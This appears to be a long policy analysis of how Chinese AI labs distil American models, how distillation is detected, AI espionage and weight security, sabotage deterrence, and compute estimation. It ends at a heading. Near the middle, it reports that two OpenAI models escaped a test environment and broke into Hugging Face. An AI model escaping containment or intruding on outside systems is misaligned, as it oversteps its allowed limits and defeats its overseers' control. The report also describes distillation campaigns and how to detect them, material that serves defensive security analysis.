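A developer can distill any model that answers questions by training another model on its written answers. Answers that include the source model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US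 AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

A developer can also use a rival's model to grade the student model's answers or filter its training data, in which case the student may never be trained on text the rival's model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so more accurate grading improves the student.

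The fourth case is accidental. People post chatbot answers online, and developers later collect them with other web text. A model can therefore pick up some of ChatGPT's phrases even if its developer has never used ChatGPT.

### Why it saves compute, and why outsiders miss it

The student's developer can skip the failed attempts that the teacher's developer had to run. If the teacher solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, its developer has to run about 100 attempts to get one good solution, but the student can train on that solution alone.

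Training on the answers is also cheap. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, training on the larger amount would take:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than 3% of the compute for V3's main training run. The student still needs a good base model, so distillation doesn't remove the need for chips.

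Outsiders cannot tell from buildings, chip shipments or power lines in China where a laboratory got the answers it trained its model on. The teacher model's chips did the heavy computing, probably in an American data center. An analyst who counts only the Chinese laboratory's computing will therefore credit its methods with ability that came from the teacher. For example, if a laboratory seems three times as efficient as its competitors, but distillation doubled its effective compute, its own methods are only 1.5 times as efficient.

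Distillation leaves some public traces. Besides the Shanghai paper, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers show that researchers use the technique, but they are weak evidence of how a company trained its best model.

### What the teacher's owner can see

The developer of the queried model has the best evidence. It can see each account's prompts and payment method, where the requests come from, and whether hundreds of accounts send similar prompts. But CNAS points out that customers can also reach many models through cloud providers such as Amazon, whose privacy promises may keep those records from the developer. If a campaign is spread over several providers, no single company can see all of it.

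In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

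Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven laboratories and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
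| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax, for which Anthropic gave no new totals.

Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba was far lower. Lawfare reported that in a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If both figures are right, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day over the following eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

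The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as if their own models had written them. The two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of its own queries would miss.

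### Accusations and replies

OpenAI had made a similar complaint shortly before Anthropic's first disclosure. In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News reported that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February disclosure.

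The US government then took up the accusations. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mostly based in China. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 launched. Other critics noted that US officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

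Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim about Fable but not to the wider accusation. In its September report, Anthropic names its older Opus models as Moonshot's target, and Moonshot could have used those for months before K3 came out. Zhipu is the only laboratory that Anthropic describes trying to distil Fable, and it gave up because of the model's cyber safeguards.

China's government has denied the accusations and defended the practice. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry calls the claims baseless and a double standard, and alleges that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but does not name the companies. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to AsiaOne.

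In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation in a joint advisory as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to MeriTalk. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

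OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Alibaba and Meituan had not responded to Reuters' questions when it published its review in November.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's or OpenAI's counts against the original logs, and both companies compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for export controls. Still, Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms, and the Chinese papers independently confirm that the practice exists. The evidence that large-scale distillation happened is therefore fairly strong, though there is much weaker evidence of how much it improved any particular model.

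### Looking for the teacher in the student

An analyst without access to the logs can look for signs of distillation in a model's answers. If a Chinese model identifies itself as Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, but the name could also have come from ordinary web text. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also have forwarded the question to Claude and returned its answer. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude in one ten-day period. An analyst can rule out forwarding by downloading the model's weights and running them. The absence of Claude's name is only weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can easily delete the name from its training data.

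Shared phrases and errors are harder to remove. Suppose two models get the same 300 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the models chose among these at random, they would pick the same one about 100 times. Finding 180 matches would be well above chance, but it would not prove copying.

Two models can choose the same wrong answers without distillation, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and most developers train on much of the same web text. Shared wrong answers are therefore weak evidence without a comparison to unrelated models. If pairs of unrelated models agree 170 times, a suspicious pair that agrees 180 times has only ten extra matches, which chance could easily produce.

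A statistical test of descent extends this comparison to thousands of answers. The analyst measures how closely the suspected student resembles several possible teachers, and how closely unrelated models resemble them. Testing the laboratory's previous model also helps. A sudden increase in resemblance to Claude, and to no other model, would be good evidence that Claude's output had entered the training data.

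Even that result would not show who collected the output or whether they did so deliberately. If Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers and another company then trained its model on Qwen's, the second model could resemble Claude even though its developer never used Claude. The test could also miss a laboratory that used Claude only to grade answers, because its model would not have learned Claude's wording.

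The teacher model's owner can run a stronger test by adding rare, harmless patterns to the answers it gives suspected accounts. If the same patterns appear in a rival's next model, they probably did not come from ordinary web text. But the rival could have removed the patterns by rewriting the answers before training, so their absence would not rule out distillation.

None of these tests measures how much ability the student model gained. A model could pick up Claude's style from a few thousand answers while learning little else, and training on Claude's grading could improve a model a lot without making it sound like Claude.

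### How much of the gap it explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS is closer to the official's view. It argues that these companies are skilled, well funded and fiercely competitive, so investing so much in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't work. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that distillation helps more than the companies' own research, since a company will also pay for a modest improvement.

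CNAS also argues that the extracted tokens, even if split among the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure, would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. An equal split would give each company only about 8 to 21 times that number. DeepSeek actually had less than 1% of the exchanges, or about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, fewer than it used to fine-tune R1.

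The September figures are much better evidence for CNAS's position. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would contain 110 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion. Alibaba's total would equal a tenth to a quarter of the text in V3's main training run, although Alibaba probably did not train on all of it.

A student model that only imitates its teacher will seldom become much better than the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning lets it find solutions that did not come from another model. This supports the view that distillation is a modest aid, but distillation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate in practice, because a rival's model can supply the problems, the first worked solutions and the grades.

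Zhipu credited GLM-5.3's gains entirely to post-training. According to Anthropic, before the release Zhipu had another American laboratory's best model solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't tell from either how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the American models.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation. But comparing ByteDance with DeepSeek or Moonshot would mix the effect of distillation with that of more computing, because ByteDance also has unusually large plans for renting Nvidia chips abroad.

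Test scores are also inconclusive evidence of distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put more effort into skills they can sell.

### Experiments that measure the gain

CNAS reports that Epoch AI made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. These results suggest the technique works, but they don't measure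 what any Chinese company gained from it.

The ideal experiment for measuring the effect of distillation would be to train a Chinese laboratory's model twice under the same conditions, once with the rival's output and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders don't have the laboratory's base model, its private data or the complete set of distilled answers, and estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

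A smaller experiment would be much cheaper. An American company could fine-tune an open-weight Chinese base model on answers from the company's own model. At the training costs DeepSeek reported for V3, training a model of that size on 400 billion tokens would cost about $150,000, not counting the cost of generating the answers.

The choice of comparison matters more than the price. The relevant gain from distilling Claude is the improvement over the best alternative available to a laboratory without access to it. Such a laboratory would write its own examples, run more reinforcement learning or use another open model as the teacher, so comparing the distilled model with the untouched base model would exaggerate the benefit.

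### If access ended

A laboratory that lost access to American models would keep the models it had already trained and any answers it had stored from the American ones. Tests would still correctly measure what the laboratory's models can do, but outsiders relying on the results could overestimate how fast it would improve by itself.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a laboratory is four months behind and keeps pace with the leader, but a share s of its progress depends on the leader's models. If access ends and nothing replaces it:

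lag in months = 4 + s × months since access ended

| Share of progress that depends on access | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 30% | 7.6 months | 11.2 months |
| 60% | 11.2 months | 18.4 months |

Nobody knows the right value of s, and it probably differs between laboratories. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory finds no substitute, but it could use stored answers for a while, distil open-weight models or learn from a Chinese competitor that had collected more answers. It could also generate its own training data, but that would take chips away from other work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could eventually leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

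Companies have already begun to restrict access. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning so that copied transcripts are less useful, and it can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity. If Chinese progress slowed after such measures, that would be evidence that it depended on distillation, but the slowdown would take time to show. If s is 30%, the gap would grow by only about a month in the first three months, which is less than the difference between published estimates of the gap.

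If every Chinese laboratory lost access to American models, American analysts and companies would also lose clues to what their rivals were building. Anthropic learned from the queries that Zhipu was working on hacking challenges before GLM-5.3 came out, and that Alibaba was using Claude to help design model architectures and build environments for reinforcement learning.

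## Espionage as a substitute for access, and its risks

If talks, joint testing and foreign access to models all ended, a government could still hack a rival's laboratory, intercept its messages or recruit its staff. Spying can reveal things that satellite images and customs records cannot, but the rival may mistake it for preparation for an attack.

### What spies are after

A state can spy to learn about a rival's program, for example by reading its plans, test results or chip inventory. It can also spy to acquire something it can use itself, such as a model's weights, source code or training methods. Sabotage damages the program, for example by corrupting its training data. Distillation can also transfer a rival model's abilities, without a break-in.

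Learning usually means moving far less data than acquiring. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a report on its test results might take up 10 megabytes. Suppose a company's equipment lets only one megabit per second leave the building:

1 terabyte of weights: 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second ≈ 93 days

10-megabyte report: 8 × 10⁷ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 80 seconds

A limit like this makes weights hard to steal but hardly protects the report.

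Espionage could be very valuable to a government without cooperative access, because it could show directly how good the rival's unreleased models are. Spies could also learn what the rival intends to use its models for and whether its own researchers think they are dangerous, which outsiders can't learn by observing buildings or chip shipments.

Stolen documents can still mislead, because staff exaggerate to their managers, leaders change their plans, and a rival can plant false papers. But having no inside source can be worse. In July 1949, American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

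### Linwei Ding and other prosecutions

The best-documented AI espionage case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that planned to train large models.

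In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for China's benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. Chhabria found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

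On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

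The case is proof that one engineer could take a great deal from Google, but it is weak evidence about what the Chinese state was doing.

Prosecutors have had similar trouble in other industries. A judge acquitted the chip maker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage against Micron, an American memory company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. Court records are therefore better evidence of what prosecutors can prove than of how much spying takes place.

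### Break-ins at AI companies

Hackers entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of how its technology worked from a staff discussion forum. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported that the hackers were not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public did not learn of the breach until 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, had exposed some customers' names and email addresses.

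Two incidents reported in 2026 involved more sensitive material. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April, on the day the company began its limited release. They could apparently use the model, which is much less than having its weights. In September, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), security researchers used Claude to get into OpenAI's code repository. Spies might have been able to do the same.

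None of these incidents has been publicly linked to a foreign government. The evidence on state hacking is broader and less specific. The security company CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked hackers (eWeek, *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, 2026), but did not identify the victims (Insurance Journal, 2026). Google has tracked one China-linked group whose targets include proprietary AI research in North America (The National CIO Review, *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*).

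Spies also recruit people with access to secrets. In June 2026, the domestic security services of five English-speaking allies warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites to approach such people, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026).

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but that is weak evidence that none has. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed national security experts who said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record is also lopsided, because American companies and courts disclose more than Chinese ones do. The United States spies too, and RAND cites a press report that US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

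### How well laboratories protect their models

RAND defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
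| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort a state makes. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they reserve their best people and tools for a few targets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how an organisation of 1,000 or more people might attack such a target. Over several years, the organisation could hack the company, recruit its staff, tamper with its hardware and study its power use for clues to its models' design.

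*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies as roughly equivalent to SL3, a security level not designed to stop a state. An earlier assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 or SL3. Both ratings are outsiders' judgements because, according to a speaker on data center security in *Security*, laboratories do not publish their levels.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that reaching SL5 would take about five years of research and development. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026. In 2024, RAND considered it "currently not feasible" to protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers, according to SecurityWeek.

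Training methods are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in messages, documents and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could give away an important idea in a conversation at a party. It also notes that stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

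### What spies saved the Soviet Union

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, gives an idea of how much time theft can save. Spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Having two sources reassured Moscow that the design was not an American deception.

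In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet atomic program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

The Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and spies could not supply more. They did help scientists make better use of the ore they had, because the plutonium design suited low-grade ore better than the simpler uranium bomb did. Stolen AI methods likewise could not replace chips, but they could help a laboratory get more from a limited number of them.

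Espionage could probably save a Chinese laboratory today less time than it could have saved the Soviet Union. If the laboratory is six months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, stealing the leader's current work can save it about six months. Stolen weights would also go out of date, so the laboratory would have to steal again or learn to make comparable models itself.

### Could spying provoke an attack?

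In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that states can frighten one another by hacking even when their motives are defensive. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. A state that fears a rival's program breaks into its networks to observe it.
2. The same access could be used for an attack.
3. A victim that discovers the intruder cannot tell which purpose it has.
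4. Since a mistake could be disastrous, the victim prepares for an attack.
5. The first state notices those preparations and becomes more afraid.

States break into networks to observe. Buchanan writes that they have to start early because gaining access can take months or years, so an intrusion may come long before anyone has decided whether to attack.

Access gained for spying could also be used for an attack, depending on which systems the intruder has reached. An intruder who controls the computers that manage a training run could read its results or ruin it, but one who can only read a manager's email would need to break in further to do much damage.

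An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify an intruder. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models, detected a break-in and suspected an AI agent acting alone. It learned only the following week that the intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. A laboratory that found such an agent in its training cluster during a crisis might suspect a rival state instead, and that state's denial would be hard to believe.

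Victims can sometimes infer the purpose of an intrusion from the choice of target. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that a Chinese hacking group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. An AI laboratory could not rely on this reasoning, because it is an obvious target for both spying and sabotage.

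The weakest step is the claim that the victim must prepare for an attack. Governments regularly discover foreign spies and usually respond with much less. After Russian spies entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds, Washington imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. A government might react more strongly if it believed that a few months' lead in AI could decide the balance of power, but no public case has tested this. The victim also has to discover the intruder before it can react, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years.

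Spying can also calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the American estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. In the early 1980s, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a Western nuclear attack. His reports helped persuade Western leaders to avoid appearing to threaten an attack.

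These examples support spying to gather information, but neither the satellites nor Gordievsky could disable a missile. Access to a training cluster is more threatening because a spy could use it to sabotage the cluster. Spying also reduces fear only when its findings are reassuring. If American spies discovered that a Chinese laboratory had secretly moved ahead, Washington would have more reason to consider sabotage.

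### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, MAIM starts from the premise that other states would find it unacceptable for one state to gain dominance through AI or lose control of it.

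Under MAIM, a state that saw its rival approaching such a breakthrough would sabotage the project. It could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centers. A state that expected this response would have little reason to attempt the breakthrough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

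To deter each other from building superintelligence, rival states must be able to see how close the other is. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither side can see well enough. Chips and data centers are poor guides to capability, as DeepSeek's success showed, and a sudden breakthrough could leave a rival too little time to react. A state might fail to notice a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one, and the extra spying needed to avoid those mistakes could itself cause a crisis.

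Even small errors in timing matter if AI advances quickly. With effective compute growing about 25-fold a year, a state relying on a three-month-old estimate would underestimate its rival's effective compute by a factor of 2.2.

It is also hard to agree on what should trigger sabotage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. If the red line were AI doing most of a laboratory's research, the laboratory itself might not know when AI's share passed 50%, and outsiders would know even less. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that sabotage would stop a determined project for long.

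Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by arguing that deterrence does not require perfect information, that large AI projects are difficult to hide from a superpower's spies, and that nuclear deterrence has worked with vague red lines. States could make the lines clearer by discussing them.

The reply about secrecy is fairly convincing for American companies, if outsiders are right to rate them at SL3. There seem to be no comparable public ratings for Chinese laboratories, so Washington may be able to see less than Beijing can. The reply about red lines is weaker when the two governments have stopped talking, because they could then clarify the lines only through public statements or sabotage itself. Pruet and colleagues also list as an open question how much computing is needed to reach key capability thresholds, so a government that knew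 a rival's exact chip count might still not know how close the rival was to a red line.

### Better security makes a program harder to read

A laboratory that kept out every foreign hacker would protect its weights, but its rival would lose a way of checking what the laboratory was doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to include shielded buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would also remove many of the clues that analysts can gather legally, such as papers and conference talks. A rival that could no longer see inside might assume the worst. If it relied on sabotage for deterrence, it might even sabotage the laboratory before the new defences were ready.

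Security against criminals involves less of a trade-off. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues for SL3 security for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. SL3 would make such theft harder, but a determined state could probably still spy.

A laboratory can also protect some things more than others. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff do not need direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise suggest that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A foreign state would then find the weights hard to steal but could still learn roughly how capable the models were. But a company's test results and training methods often sit in the same documents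 and message threads, so a spy who can read one can usually take the other.

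## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Without an inside source, an analyst has to get from buildings to models by calculation. Huawei's Horinger campus can serve as the example, because Cottier and Bye have already estimated its running chips at 81,000 H100e. The rest of the calculation needs a utilisation rate and a training time:

81,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

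| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 81,000 H100e | Images and estimated chip sales |
| Peak speed per H100e | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Definition of the unit |
| Number format | 8 bits | Assumed |
| Utilisation | 35% | Assumed; Huawei has reported 30% for a smaller run |
| Training time | 90 days | Assumed |
| Share of the campus training one model | 100% | Assumed, and almost certainly too high |

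If the developer trains the model at 16 bits, the total falls by half, to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. But the H100e also counts a chip's speed with 8-bit integers, which are less suited to training. If Huawei's chips reach their 8-bit speed only with integers, the lower total is correct.

The campus probably has many users, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips when they can get them. If training one model used a third of the campus's computing capacity, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision.

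Even that is more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed under. backslashN points out that this limit includes post-training. Horinger therefore seems to have enough chips to train a serious model, but total compute is a poor guide to how good the model would be. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Epoch AI argues that this relationship has weakened as developers rely more on distillation, synthetic data and post-training.

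### How the errors combine

Errors in this calculation multiply. An analyst who assumes twice the true number of chips and three times the true share gets an estimate six times the true value. But errors with unrelated causes are seldom all too high or all too low, so multiplying the worst cases together exaggerates the uncertainty. The usual method is to square the logarithm of each error factor, add the squares and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined error factor.

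Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 for the chips, 1.5 for utilisation, 3 for the share used in training and 6 for algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, so the last factor means the rival's methods could be a year more or less advanced than assumed.

√[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 6)²] ≈ 2.25

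total error factor = e^2.25 ≈ 9.5

Multiplying the four factors would have given 54. Leaving out efficiency gives 3.9, which is the error in training compute alone.

If the analyst's central assumption were that the run used a third of the campus, training compute would lie between about 4 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute would lie between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁷, a 90-fold range. The analyst could not say whether the run was larger or smaller than a typical Claude run. By comparison, Epoch AI expects the fourth building to raise the campus's capacity to 104,000 H100e, an increase of only 28%.

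The same arithmetic shows which information would be worth paying for.

| What the analyst learns exactly | Error in training compute | Error in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.9× | 9.5× |
| Number of chips | 3.2× | 8.5× |
| Utilisation | 3.7× | 9.1× |
| Share used for training | 2.2× | 7.1× |
| All three | none | 6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 3.9× | 3.9× |

Sharper satellite images would mainly improve the chip count, and a better chip count would hardly change the error in the final estimate. The images are still worth buying for other purposes, such as finding out whether a new building has opened.

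Knowing how a laboratory divides its chips between training and other work would help more. Anthropic considers this split important enough to be one of three measurements it has begun to publish, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A rival laboratory has no reason to do the same, so the information would have to come from cloud bills or spies. Efficiency matters most, and the best public evidence about it comes from testing the models a rival has released.

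### Estimates that share a source

Averaging several estimates reduces the error much less when their mistakes are related. If two unrelated estimates are each good to within a factor of 2, their average is good to within a factor of about 1.6. If most of the error in both comes from the same source (a correlation of 0.8), the average is good only to within a factor of 1.9. Averaging ten such estimates would be hardly any more accurate.

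Public estimates of Chinese computing share many of the same sources. Epoch AI relied mainly on Patel and colleagues for its count of Huawei's 910C. ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei's chips and for legal imports from Epoch AI, and these account for about 1.2 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's national total. Cottier and Bye's figure for Horinger also rests on Epoch AI's sales data. An analyst who saw these figures agree might wrongly conclude that four teams had counted Huawei's chips separately.

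One piece of news can also change several estimates at once. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Epoch AI's smuggling model depends heavily on the same case, so if the prosecutors have exaggerated, both estimates are too high.

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives China's official total for the end of June, which doesn't depend on American estimates of chip sales. The total is about 2.2 million H100 equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

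Xinhua also reports that computing facilities nationwide were 71.4% utilised. Using that figure instead of Corvino's guess of 20% would cut ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate from 2.8 million H100e to about 780,000. But the two percentages probably measure different things. Officials may be counting occupied racks, for example, and their figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

A better independent check may come from the prospectuses of Chinese chip designers that plan to go public. ChinaTalk expects these to show more clearly how many chips the companies have sold.

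### Updating on a new sign

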